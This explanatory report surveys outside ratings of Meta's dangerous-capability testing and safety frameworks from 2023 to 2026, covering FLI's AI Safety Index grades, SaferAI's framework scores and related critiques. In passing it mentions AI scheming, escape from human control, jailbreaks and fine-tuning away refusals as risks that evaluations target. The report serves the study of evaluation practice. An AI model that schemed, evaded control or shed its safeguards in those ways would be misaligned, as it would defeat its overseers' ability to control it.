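# Outside ratings and critiques of how Meta assesses dangerous AI capabilities

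## Meta's risk assessments and the groups that graded them

Since 2023, Meta has published accounts of how it checks its large AI models for the ability to help cause severe harm. Outside groups have evaluated these accounts, some by giving scores and others by writing critiques of a single document. Meta has often, but not always, been rated near the bottom among leading developers.

Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through biological weapons, cyberattacks or escape from human control. Ordinary safety testing examines how a model behaves, such as whether it refuses to write a scam email. These evaluations instead measure what the model could do if it did not refuse, so testers have to work to draw the ability out with tools, computing time, careful prompting or further training. Researchers call this elicitation, and a low score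 after little elicitation is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

How much a model's refusals matter depends on who holds its weights, the very long list of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Meta became known in AI for open release, which means publishing the weights for anyone to download, as it did with its Llama models. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's own service, where the developer can watch for misuse and quickly tighten the safeguards. With an open release, anyone with the expertise and computing power can fine-tune the model, or train it further, to add skills or remove the refusals.

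Developers describe their work on these risks in two kinds of documents. A safety framework is a standing set of published rules for finding severe risks and deciding what to do about them. Most frameworks set thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the developer must add stronger safeguards or halt. Developers publish a system card with a particular model to report its tests and safeguards. Meta has used several names for its system cards, and in 2023 and 2024 it included this material in long research papers.

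### The Llama 2 and Llama 3 papers

Meta's paper *Llama 2* (July 2023) describes red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad answers) by more than 350 people. Nearly all of it concerned the models' behaviour. For instance, the researchers counted how many prompts per person per hour drew a violating answer, a figure that fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds for the version with 7 billion parameters. They also tested whether the models could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. They wrote two sentences about those tests, calling the findings marginal and mitigated and promising to continue the work.

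A year later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covered dangerous capabilities in much more detail. Meta ran two human uplift trials, which compare how well people do a harmful or related task with and without a model's help. In one, 62 volunteers from inside the company attempted a hacking challenge with only the open internet, then a different challenge with the largest Llama 3 model as well. In the other, teams of two spent six hours planning a fictitious biological or chemical attack, some with only the internet and some with Llama 3 too, and specialists scored the plans. Neither trial showed significant uplift. Meta concluded that release carried a low risk of adding to the danger of biological or chemical attack, and it published the weights.

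### The Seoul commitments and Meta's first framework

Between those two papers, in May 2024, Meta and fifteen other companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. Each promised to publish a protocol for evaluating its models for severe risks and mitigating what it found. Four more companies joined later. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, METR had proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and the first appeared that September. By December 2025 twelve developers, including Meta, had published one.

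Before the promise, critics who thought Meta's tests inadequate could only compare them with their own idea of a good test. With a framework, they can also look at other companies' frameworks and at whether the company's later conduct matches its own. If a developer writes that it will not release a model above a certain threshold, anyone can ask whether the threshold makes sense and whether the tests published with the next model could have detected that the model crossed it.

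METR compared twelve frameworks and listed nine elements that recur across them, including capability thresholds, security for model weights, conditions for halting development, and efforts to draw out a model's full capabilities during tests. Meta's framework was one of only six that had all nine. But METR recorded only whether each element was present, so a vague threshold counted the same as a precise one. Groups that graded the quality of the rules could judge the same framework quite differently.

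Meta (2025) issued that text, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025, and opened it by citing the Seoul commitments, which it had signed in May 2024. The framework covers two domains, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also covered AI that speeds up AI research, according to METR's table.) For each domain Meta listed catastrophic outcomes, such as the fully automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network, along with threat scenarios that might lead there. It then defined three levels of risk:

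- Moderate: the model would give no significant uplift towards a threat scenario, and Meta may release it.
- High: the model would give significant uplift without enabling any scenario outright, and Meta will hold it back until mitigations bring the risk down to moderate.
- Critical: the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, so development stops.

Meta wrote in a footnote that the science of evaluation was not robust enough to produce definitive numbers for uplift, and it left the final assessment to senior decision-makers. It also said it intended to keep releasing models openly, arguing that sharing weights makes a model easier to understand and lets the wider community assess it independently.

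When Meta's framework appeared, no US law required the company to follow it. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* criticized this at the time. The situation has since changed in part. METR notes that California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework.

### From Llama 4 to Muse Spark

Llama 4 came out on 5 April 2025, two months after the framework. NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct* (2025) page reproduces its model card, the short technical description that accompanies a download. In the "Critical Risks" section, Meta gave one paragraph each to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials, to child safety and to cyberattacks. The paragraphs describe the kinds of test Meta ran but include no scores. Llama 4 was by far Meta's most prominent release that year, and the card's lack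 of detail matters for several of the ratings.

The first document that Meta called a preparedness report covered Code World Model, a smaller open-weights model of 32 billion parameters that writes and reasons about code. In September 2025, Song, Ney and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, used cybersecurity and chemical and biological tests to compare it with three models that anyone could already download: Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. On Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, Code World Model solved 10 and the others solved between 7 and 11, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a later copy dated May 2026. The team judged the model to be at the moderate level, and Meta released the weights.

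This argument concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and models already make possible. It can rely on less accurate tests than a claim of absolute safety could, because an error that affects all four models equally does not change the comparison. It does not show whether the models already in circulation are safe.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published on 8 April, introduced a new series of risk reports and a framework that replaced Meta's earlier rules. The new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* keeps the two old domains and adds loss of control, which Meta defines as people losing the ability to steer, change, confine or switch off an AI system capable of serious effects in the world, with no practical way to regain it. A model now reaches the high level if it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario,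 a lower bar than uniquely enabling one. Meta also explicitly distinguished between internal, limited, controlled, closed and open deployment, and committed to publishing a preparedness report with every frontier release, closed or open.

The first report under the new rules was Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026. Muse Spark is a closed model that runs inside Meta AI, the company's assistant. The report is more than 150 pages long and covers the three domains of catastrophic risk, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), and behaviours such as deception and sycophancy. It also includes findings by Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation. Meta followed it with the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) on 3 June and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) on 9 July. Muse Spark is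 no longer Meta's strongest model, because Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) presented two more capable ones on 12 October.

### Who does the grading, and what they can see

The groups that grade Meta measure different things, which is one reason their verdicts do not always agree. Some rank companies on many aspects of safety, including risk assessment. The best-known of these rankings is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Others, such as the French non-profit SaferAI, score a company's risk-management framework against what they consider good practice.

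Transparency raters score companies on what they disclose. The *Meta Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores Meta's disclosures question by question. It gives a zero, for example, where Meta did not name the five largest public datasets it trained on. A company could do well on such a rating by describing poor tests in full.

Individual researchers and policy analysts tend to read a single document closely. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the threshold for cyber outcomes as very high, and the Center for AI Policy called Meta's thresholds narrow and ambiguous. Opponents of open release, by contrast, object to the decision to publish weights, and the quality of Meta's testing is at most a supporting point in their argument.

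Nearly all of these graders work from public documents. They were not present when senior staff at Meta decided what counted as significant uplift. They also cannot check every test against the scenario it is supposed to represent, because Meta withheld the detailed steps of its threat scenarios, saying it wanted to better understand how to balance transparency and security. A grader therefore often cannot tell whether Meta never ran a test or ran it without disclosing it. For example, the Llama 4 card has no scores, so a reader can conclude that Meta disclosed little but can only guess how well Meta tested.

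Because Llama's weights are open, anyone with enough computing power could download a model, run different tests and compare the results with Meta's. Meta has cited this as a reason for releasing weights, and it gave critics of Meta's tests some of their best evidence. Muse Spark is closed, so outsiders depend far more on Meta's own report and on what invited testers such as Apollo Research publish.

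### Two different complaints

A low grade for Meta can rest on either of two objections, and they call for different remedies.

One criticism is that the test was poor. In the hacking tests for Code World Model, Meta let each model use only two basic tools, a Bash command line and a Python interpreter. Meta acknowledged in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* that this might underestimate what the models could do with a richer set of tools. It could test this criticism by running the challenges again with better tools. If the scores barely moved, the criticism would be much weaker.

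The other objection is that no test would justify releasing these weights. People who hold this view can accept every score in the report. They object that Meta cannot recall weights once strangers have copied them, and that those strangers can retrain the model or connect it to better tools developed after the tests. More testing would not resolve this objection. Meta could resolve it by keeping the weights private, but that would not fix a badly designed test.

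Some criticisms are partly about the testing and partly about the release of the model's weights. Song and colleagues left malicious fine-tuning out of their assessment because they assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. Meta could fill this gap in the testing by fine-tuning the model and measuring the result. But the gap would be less serious if Meta had not been about to release the weights publicly.

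## The AI Safety Index and its grades for Meta, 2024 to 2026

The overall grade in the AI Safety Index combines the two complaints with unrelated matters, such as how a company treats whistleblowers. Meta has never scored above D+ overall in the index's four editions. Only one of the six parts of that grade covers how well a company tests for dangerous capabilities, and Meta's marks on that part have changed differently from its overall grade.

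### From evidence to a letter grade

The Future of Life Institute published the first edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), on 11 December 2024, covering six companies. Staff at the institute chose 42 indicators, each a specific practice or result that differs between companies, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its models. They sorted the indicators into six domains: Risk Assessment, Current Harms, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, Governance & Accountability, and Transparency, which they later renamed Information Sharing. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) kept essentially the same six domains, with 37 indicators and nine companies.

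For each indicator, staff gather evidence on every company, mostly from system cards, research papers, policy documents and news reports. They also send the companies a questionnaire. In 2024 Meta only pointed them to material it had already published. It did not answer the questionnaire for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), published in July, or its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), published in December. Meta first filled in the questionnaire in 2026.

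Staff arrange all this in grading sheets that set the companies side by side and send them to a panel of six to eight outside experts, most of them academics. Each panellist reads the evidence for a whole domain and gives every company a single grade for it, from A+ to F, rather than scoring each indicator. The institute sets no weights within a domain, so one panellist may care mostly about human uplift trials while another ignores them. Panellists can add short comments, and not everyone grades every domain. The institute gives them a short description of each grade and asks them to apply it as an absolute standard, so in principle every company could fail.

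Each letter grade corresponds to a number on the US college scale, where an A is 4.0, a D is 1.0 and an F is 0, and a plus or minus changes the number by about a third of a point. The institute averages the panellists' numbers to get a score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores with equal weight to get the overall score. In 2024 Meta's domain scores were 1.50, 1.18, 0.35, 0.17, 0.80 and 0. Their average is 0.67, slightly higher than the 0.65 that the institute printed. Both figures are below 0.7, where a D- starts, so Meta's grade is an F either way.

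| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall** | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Place | 6th of 6 | 5th of 7 | 6th of 8 | 4th of 9 |
| Risk Assessment | D+ | D | D | D+ |
| Current Harms | D | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Safety Frameworks | F | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Existential Safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance & Accountability | D- | D- | D | D+ |
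| Information Sharing | F | D | D- | D+ |

The overall score doubled over the four editions, while the letter for Risk Assessment ended where it had started.

Small differences in these scores mean little. In December 2025 Meta scored 1.10 and Z.ai, a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, scored 1.12. If four panellists grade a domain and one of them raises Meta's grade by a single step, say from D to D+, Meta's overall score rises by a little over 0.01. Two such changes would have put Meta ahead of Z.ai. The gap between Meta and the leading group was much larger. Google DeepMind, in third place, scored 2.08, almost a full letter grade above Meta.

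### Last overall in 2024, but not on testing

Meta came last of six companies overall in 2024, just behind xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which scored 0.75. Meta ranked above xAI on Risk Assessment, with a D+ (1.50), the same letter grade as Zhipu (1.55). xAI got an F (0) because it had published no substantive pre-release evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each got a C (2.10), and Anthropic got a C+ (2.67).

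Meta matched or beat xAI in four of the six domains but finished lower overall because of Transparency & Communication, where xAI scored 2.23 and Meta scored zero. The evidence in that domain covered lobbying on safety rules, testimony to policymakers, leaders' public statements about catastrophic risks, a Stanford transparency score, and how openly each company reported its safety evaluations.

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of their main reasons, the reviewers objected that Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had lobbied against safety rules, including the EU AI Act and SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. They also marked Meta down because its leaders had repeatedly dismissed extreme AI risks, and gave xAI credit for supporting SB 1047.

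Meta ranked last overall in 2024 but fifth on Risk Assessment, 0.05 points behind Zhipu and far ahead of xAI. Its overall rank therefore doesn't prove that it had the worst tests.

### What the Risk Assessment grade covers

Since July 2025 the Future of Life Institute has used the same six indicators for this domain:

- **Dangerous capability evaluations:** whether the company runs them before it releases a model.
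- **Elicitation:** how clearly the company explains its methods.
- **Human uplift trials:** whether the company runs them, and publishes the methods and results.
- **Independent review:** whether outside experts check that the company's own evaluations were sound and that it interpreted them correctly.
- **External testing before release:** whether unaffiliated testers get meaningful access to the model, and how free they are to choose their methods and publish.
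- **Bug bounties:** whether the company rewards or credits outsiders who report ways to make the model behave dangerously.

The 2024 set had no separate indicators for elicitation or independent review, but it included one for forecasting a model's dangers before training and one for outside researchers' access after release. On researcher access, staff wrote in Meta's column that the model weights were available for researchers to use. If that entry influenced the panel, open release helped Meta's Risk Assessment grade that year.

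The meaning of the letter grades also changed. In 2024, a C meant a serious effort with notable limitations, a D meant that the company's assessments were "insufficient to gauge risk levels", and an F meant that it had not seriously engaged in risk assessment. On that wording, Meta's D+ was fairly harsh, because it meant that someone could read everything Meta had published about testing Llama 3 and still not know how dangerous the model was.

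By 2026 the Future of Life Institute had longer descriptions of its grades. A C now means partial assessments, with uneven validity or elicitation and little external input. A D means fragmented assessments, with weak validity and elicitation and no external review. An F means no credible assessment. Each description also covers results, with serious harms "mostly controlled" at C, "poorly controlled" at D and uncontrolled at F.

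That last addition is awkward because it partly mixes how well a company tests its models with how well it controls their harms. A company could run excellent tests, discover that its model is dangerous, publish the finding and still have the harms poorly controlled. On a strict reading, a panellist could also mark a company down here for releasing weights, since nobody can control what strangers do with them. The institute defines the domain as the rigour and comprehensiveness of assessments, and presumably most panellists grade it that way.

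### What reviewers wrote about Meta's tests

The criticism was most specific in 2024. Staff recorded that Meta had tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model, could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. They found no tests for autonomy, manipulation, or scheming, in which a model pursues its own hidden aims. The Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers credited Meta for evaluating its models before release but considered the untested threats critical.

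Staff added their own comment that Meta's descriptions of its two uplift trials did not mention removing the model's safety mitigations. They wrote that removing them would be critical for a model with open weights. If the volunteers used a version of Llama 3 that refused some of their requests, the trials would understate the help available to someone who downloads the weights and trains the refusals away.

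By July 2025 Meta had released Llama 4, whose model card gave no test scores, and Meta's Risk Assessment grade had slipped to a D. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers found meaningful efforts to assess large-scale risks at only three companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They said the other four lacked basic documentation, with capability evaluations and model cards mostly absent. This criticism fits Meta less well than the rest of the group, since Meta scored 1.0, while Zhipu scored 0.35 and xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek scored zero.

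The institute advised Meta to do more risk assessment and to publish its evaluations in future model cards. This implies that Meta both tested and reported too little, but it doesn't show which fault was worse. One reviewer also criticized the leading companies, saying that developers usually fail to explain how a given test relates to the risk it is supposed to measure. The reviewer had "very low confidence" that companies were detecting dangerous capabilities in time.

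In December 2025, Meta's grade stayed the same, but the Future of Life Institute's comments on the company were warmer. The institute listed Meta's published safety framework as progress, and asked for broader, deeper and more rigorous risk assessments, clearer methods, and more substantial model cards. It credited xAI and Z.ai, but not Meta, with sharing more about their assessments than they had in July. Meta had no frontier model by then, but the institute kept it in the ranking for one more round because it was still investing in superintelligence research.

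The 2026 panel graded a different kind of document, the long report on Muse Spark. Reviewers placed Meta "a step behind" the three leaders, noting that Meta had run more internal and external evaluations but had left out manipulation. That omission can't explain much of the gap between Meta's D+ and OpenAI's C+, because the Future of Life Institute's grading sheet lists no manipulation tests for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 either, and two reviewers still singled out OpenAI for the breadth of its coverage.

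Human uplift trials and independent reviews don't explain the difference in grades either, because none of the nine companies had run such a trial on the model under review or commissioned an independent review of its evaluations. The remaining difference must lie in how panellists judged the quality of the tests, but the published comments on Meta are too short to show what they had in mind.

### How the index treats open weights

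Two indicators deal directly with downloadable weights, and both were in the Current Harms category in all four editions. A panellist who objected to Llama's release on principle could therefore mark Meta down in that category without affecting its Risk Assessment grade.

The first is about fine-tuning, where the Future of Life Institute distinguishes two kinds of access. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on the company's own servers, where its safety filters stay on. Others release the full weights, and then only tamper-resistant safeguards, which are built to survive retraining, would hold. In 2024 the institute's staff recorded only that the weights of Llama 3.1 405B were public. In 2026 they recorded that Meta had kept Muse Spark's weights private and that the older Llama models had no tamper-resistant safeguards.

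The other indicator covers privacy, where open weights help. Someone who runs a model on their own computer doesn't have to send their conversations to its developer. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute noted that Meta recorded people's conversations with its assistant and used them to improve the service, but that users could avoid this because the weights were freely available. By 2026 the indicator formally included private hosting, which had its own row in the grading sheet.

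That row seems to contain a mistake. It appears to give Meta a "Yes" for making its frontier weights available, but two pages earlier staff recorded that Meta had protected them. The row has eight entries for nine companies, so the "Yes" may belong to another company. If it is Meta's, it is probably left over from the Llama years.

The same decision can therefore count both for and against a company within one domain, and without fixed grading weights, no formula determines the net effect. The 2024 comments suggest that the net effect for Meta was negative. Reviewers criticised Meta for publishing its frontier model weights, because malicious users can easily remove the safeguards. The institute reported no reviewer praising the privacy benefit.

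OpenAI scored 1.68 on Current Harms and Meta scored 1.18, even though Meta's Llama did better than OpenAI's GPT-4o on two of three benchmarks. In Scale AI's test of adversarial prompts, GPT-4o committed 67 violations and Llama 3.1 405B committed 10. In a jailbreaking contest run by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded on about 4% of requests to GPT-4o and 2% of requests to Llama. On the third benchmark, GPT-4o refused 63% of inappropriate requests and Llama refused 59%. Open weights are the most likely reason for at least part of the difference in scores, although Llama also lacked watermarks on its output. Half a point in one domain changes the overall score by only about 0.08.

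Reviewers also discussed open release in domains other than Current Harms. Under Governance & Accountability, the Future of Life Institute reported their view that releasing advanced models had enabled misuse and undermined accountability. Under Existential Safety, where Meta got an F, they acknowledged that its open approach might reduce some risks from concentrated power. Two of the Institute's later recommendations to Meta were also about weights. In July 2025 it urged Meta to invest in tamper-resistant safeguards, and in December it asked Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights at all.

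Meta's Current Harms grade fell from D+ to D- even though Meta kept Muse Spark closed, which suggests that open weights had not been the main reason for its low grade. The Future of Life Institute had added indicators on major safety incidents and on military use. One reviewer called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues", citing a jury verdict that led to $375 million in penalties. The institute's staff also had no results for Muse Spark on any of the domain's four sets of safety benchmarks, while every other company had scores on all of them.

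### Two accounts of Meta's bug bounty

In the executive summary of its 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute lists two signs of progress at Meta: the more detailed safety framework, and that "bug bounties cover catastrophic risk factors". The second would be relevant to Risk Assessment. Such a bounty might pay someone for getting past the safeguards on biological weapons. Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for jailbreaks of that sort, and OpenAI $25,000.

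The grading sheet contradicts this. In it, staff described a Meta programme that has run since 2023 and covers only privacy and security issues, such as extracting training data from a model. The programme pays $500 to $30,000, and staff noted no update since the release of Muse Spark.

The sheet is more reliable than the summary because it specifies scope and payment, and it matches what the Future of Life Institute recorded in 2024, when reviewers complained that Meta's bounty focused narrowly on privacy. The line in the summary has no supporting details. It may come from Meta's questionnaire answers, which the panellists received along with the sheets, or from a drafting error. The 2026 report has at least one other inconsistency of this kind, giving OpenAI a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the accompanying text.

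If the line is an error introduced in writing the summary, it did not affect Meta's grade, but if panellists believed it when they graded, the D+ may be slightly generous. Either way, the summary alone is not enough to conclude that Meta has a bounty for catastrophic risks.

### How much weight the grades can bear

Nearly everything in the grading sheets comes from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also says it has difficulty telling whether a company has poor practices or just discloses them poorly.

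In 2024, for example, Zhipu scored slightly higher than Meta on Risk Assessment, even though staff found that Meta had tested for biological risks and run two uplift trials, and had no record of Zhipu doing either. Zhipu had answered the questionnaire, telling the Future of Life Institute that it used an outside partner for its capability tests and forecast dangerous capabilities before training. Staff found no such forecasts from Meta. The sheets don't show whether Zhipu took more care than Meta in some respects or was only more forthcoming.

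Experts who can weigh the indicators freely can give one well-designed uplift trial more credit than several weak benchmarks, whereas a fixed formula would reward a company for nominally meeting each indicator. But this freedom also means that nobody outside can trace a grade to its causes. The institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes only a selection of comments. Outsiders can't tell, for instance, how much the missing tests for autonomy lowered Meta's grade in 2024, or whether better elicitation would have raised its D in 2025.

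Grades from different editions are also harder to compare because the indicators, the panel and the descriptions of the letter grades all changed. Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur served on every panel, which gives the grades some continuity, but it is still safer to compare Meta with other companies in the same edition than with itself two years earlier.

The index is also not fully independent of other ratings. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute took the assessment for its Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI, the French non-profit, so the marks Meta's framework lost in both ratings in mid-2025 come from a single assessment. In later editions the institute used SaferAI's indicators but left the scoring to its own panel.

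The Future of Life Institute, which organises the index, exists to reduce large-scale risks from technology and campaigns on AI. In October 2025 it issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Two months later it made endorsement of that statement one of the index's indicators. Another indicator is whether a company filled in the institute's own questionnaire. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute or declining to cooperate with it. Both are among the ten indicators under Information Sharing, so they affect Meta's overall score but not its Risk Assessment grade.

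The panel is open to a similar objection. The Future of Life Institute says it chose people without conflicts of interest, and in 2024 it favoured academics and leaders of non-profits for that reason. This guards against financial ties to the companies, but not against strong views the panellists already held. Krueger's research aims to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Revanur founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, while Meta lobbied against SB 1047. The institute accepts that panellists' backgrounds shape their judgments.

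It is harder to say how much this distorts Meta's position. A panel that worries a lot about catastrophe will probably grade every company severely, and none has ever scored above C+ overall. That would lower Meta's grade but not its rank. To lower its rank, the panel would have to be biased against Meta in particular, or against something Meta did and its rivals did not. Hostility to open weights is the obvious possibility in the editions up to 2025, but the panel's comments on Risk Assessment in 2024 were about missing tests. Readers can check those comments against what Meta published about Llama 3, but they have to trust the panel's judgment that the missing tests warranted a D+ rather than a C- or a D.

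## Ratings of Meta's safety framework and of its disclosures

Two other groups publish narrower ratings than the AI Safety Index. SaferAI scores what companies promise in their safety frameworks, and researchers at Stanford score how much companies disclose about their models. Meta has come first in one of these ratings and close to the bottom in others. Its rank changed both when Meta changed its practices and when the raters changed what they counted.

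### The policy review before the Bletchley summit

One of the earliest rankings predates Meta's framework by more than a year. On 27 October 2023, just before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government published 42 best practices for developers of the most advanced models. Six companies released their safety policies the same day, at the government's request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, a group led from Cambridge, compared these policies with the best practices. Fifteen researchers gave each company 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for each it might have met and 0 for each it failed, so a perfect score was 84.

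Meta got 48%, an F on the group's scale and the lowest score of the six companies. Amazon got 58%, OpenAI 74%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75% each, and Anthropic 82%.

Meta lost most of its points in the categories of securing model weights and of preventing and monitoring misuse. A company that publishes its weights can hardly do well in either, which the reviewers acknowledged by quoting the government's comments on open release. None of the six companies had prepared to withdraw a model quickly, though a closed developer could at least have begun preparing.

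The reviewers didn't criticise Meta's tests for dangerous capabilities in their comments, and they gave the company good marks for prioritising research on AI risks. Meta therefore probably came last much more because of open release than because of weak testing. The reviewers called their work a rapid review and invited others to rescore the companies in their public spreadsheet. One reviewer, Zach Stein-Perlman, also runs AI Lab Watch, another scorecard on which Meta did badly, so the two low ratings are not fully independent.

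### How SaferAI turns a framework into a percentage

SaferAI's ratings are far more detailed. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, explained the method and applied it to all twelve companies that had published a framework. They used 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four dimensions that count equally:

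- **Risk identification:** which dangers the company looks for, and how it works out the ways they could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk the company will accept, and which thresholds it sets to stay within that limit.
- **Risk treatment:** what safeguards the company will use, and how it will check that they work.
- **Risk governance:** who makes the decisions, and who checks the people who make them.

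A company's score on each criterion ranges from 0%, if its framework does not mention the matter, to 100%, if the framework could hardly treat it better. Only acknowledging the matter earns 10%. A firm "we will" scores higher than "we may consider" because outsiders can later check whether the company kept a firm promise.

The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a sheet of scores on SaferAI's scheme from July 2025, gives Meta 36% for this dimension, the highest of the five companies listed. The score combines two parts. The first covers setting limits on unacceptable outcomes. Meta got 90% for describing those outcomes in words and 0% on each of two criteria that required numbers, for an equally weighted average of 30%. It also got 0% for the process by which it set the limits, which counts for a fifth of this part and lowers the score to 24%. The second part,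 which has almost twice the weight, covers turning the limits into working thresholds, and Meta scored 43% on it.

A company can lead its peers and still have a low score. Stelling and colleagues say they deliberately set the standard above current practice to show how far AI companies are from industries with decades of experience.

### From "very weak" to third place

SaferAI first rated Meta in October 2024, before Meta had a safety framework. *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024) reported the results in TIME. SaferAI rated risk management "very weak" at Meta and the French developer Mistral, "weak" at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and "moderate" at Anthropic, which scored highest of the six companies with 2.2 out of 5. xAI scored lowest, with 0.

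The order had changed nine months later, in July 2025, when SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) noted that DeepMind had scored twice as high as Meta in the previous round, and described the two rounds as the same analysis.

SaferAI used all of companies' public documents in 2024, including system cards and research papers, but only their safety frameworks in 2025, according to Stelling and colleagues. It reasoned that a framework commits a company to continuing practices while a system card may describe something done once, that large companies publish more of everything, and that model cards vary too much in depth to compare fairly.

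The change probably helped Meta, because SaferAI now rated only its framework, published in February 2025, and did not consider the Llama 4 model card, which lacked test scores. DeepMind objected that SaferAI had not taken all of DeepMind's safety work into account, but SaferAI had left some of it out by design. Meta's rise therefore shows that its written plan compared well with other companies' plans. It is not evidence that Meta had begun to test its models better.

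Meta's scores in July were also very uneven. Its 33% on risk identification was the highest of the five companies (Future of Life Institute, *Risk Identification*, 2025), and its 15% on governance was the lowest (Future of Life Institute, *Risk Governance*, 2025). These two scores and the 36% for risk analysis average 28%, but SaferAI published a total of 22%. Either Meta did very badly on the remaining dimension, risk treatment, or SaferAI revised some scores before publishing the total.

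In the later paper on twelve frameworks, Meta came fourth with 21%:

| | Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Google DeepMind | Median of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall** | **21%** | 34% | 33% | 24% | 20% | 18% |
| Identification | **23%** | 26% | 32% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Analysis | **27%** | 21% | 28% | 18% | 21% | 17% |
| Treatment | **20%** | 41% | 38% | 24% | 27% | 21% |
| Governance | **15%** | 49% | 35% | 38% | 11% | 20% |

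Stelling and colleagues give Meta 30% for risk analysis in one passage but 27% in their tables, and 27% fits the overall score better. They disclose that SaferAI helped G42, which ranked third, write its framework. Without G42, Meta would have ranked third of eleven.

Meta's fourth-place score was also only three points above the median. Meta could have more than doubled its score, to 51%, by adopting the best commitment any company had already made on each criterion.

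### Which wording gained points and which lost them

Meta did best on threat modelling, which means working out step by step how a model could contribute to a disaster. Stelling and colleagues gave it 41%, the highest of the twelve. They credited Meta for stating that it works out scenarios for every catastrophe on its list and maps "the potential causal pathways" to each, and for publishing some of those scenarios.

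For example, Meta listed stages in the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, such as getting into the network, finding sensitive data and moving from one machine to another. It also said that the ability to complete difficult hacking challenges as reliably as a professional would make such a takeover possible. These details help test designers because they specify what a test has to detect. No company in the comparison published estimates of how likely or how severe its scenarios were.

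Meta got 75%, again the highest mark, for stating the outcomes it wanted to prevent. One was "widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations via scaled long-form fraud and scams". Google DeepMind got 10% on the same criterion because it referred to a heightened risk of "severe harm" without defining the term.

Meta scored much lower on explaining how safe a model must be. Its rule for holding back a high-risk model until mitigations bring the risk down to "moderate levels" earned 10% because, according to Stelling and colleagues, Meta had not defined what counted as moderate. The framework defines it as no significant uplift, but this leaves "significant" undefined, so readers can't work out how often a safeguard may fail before Meta has to hold a model back. No other company gave a usable figure either. As an example of one, Stelling and colleagues suggest requiring that jailbreaks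 succeed less than 1% of the time.

Meta's promise to stop development scored 50%, which three other companies matched and none beat. Stelling and colleagues accepted that the promise was clear but objected to its trigger, because Meta would stop only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. If a new model could guide someone through a cyberattack but a rival's model could already do the same, Meta would not have to stop, however much damage the attack might do. The threshold therefore builds in the marginal-risk argument, and people who accept that argument will see less of a flaw here than SaferAI did.

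Meta also committed to stress-testing its safeguards against misuse, but only for "models that are not being considered for external release", according to the text quoted by Stelling and colleagues. As worded, the commitment did not cover models whose weights Meta meant to publish. Stelling and colleagues still gave Meta 25% for its ability to show that its safeguards are good enough, and no company scored higher on that criterion.

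Governance was Meta's weakest dimension. Meta scored 75% for having a clear procedure for deciding whether a model may go ahead, but 0% for internal audit and 10% for external audit. It had explained how its leaders would decide, but had said almost nothing about how anyone independent of them would check the decision. Low audit scores were common. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI, got 0% for internal audit.

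### How firm the SaferAI scores are

Comparing SaferAI's two rounds of scoring gives a rough check on its consistency. Between July and the later paper, Meta's score fell from 90% to 50% for its promise to stop development, from 90% to 75% for stating unacceptable outcomes, and from 25% to 10% for defining how well safeguards must work.

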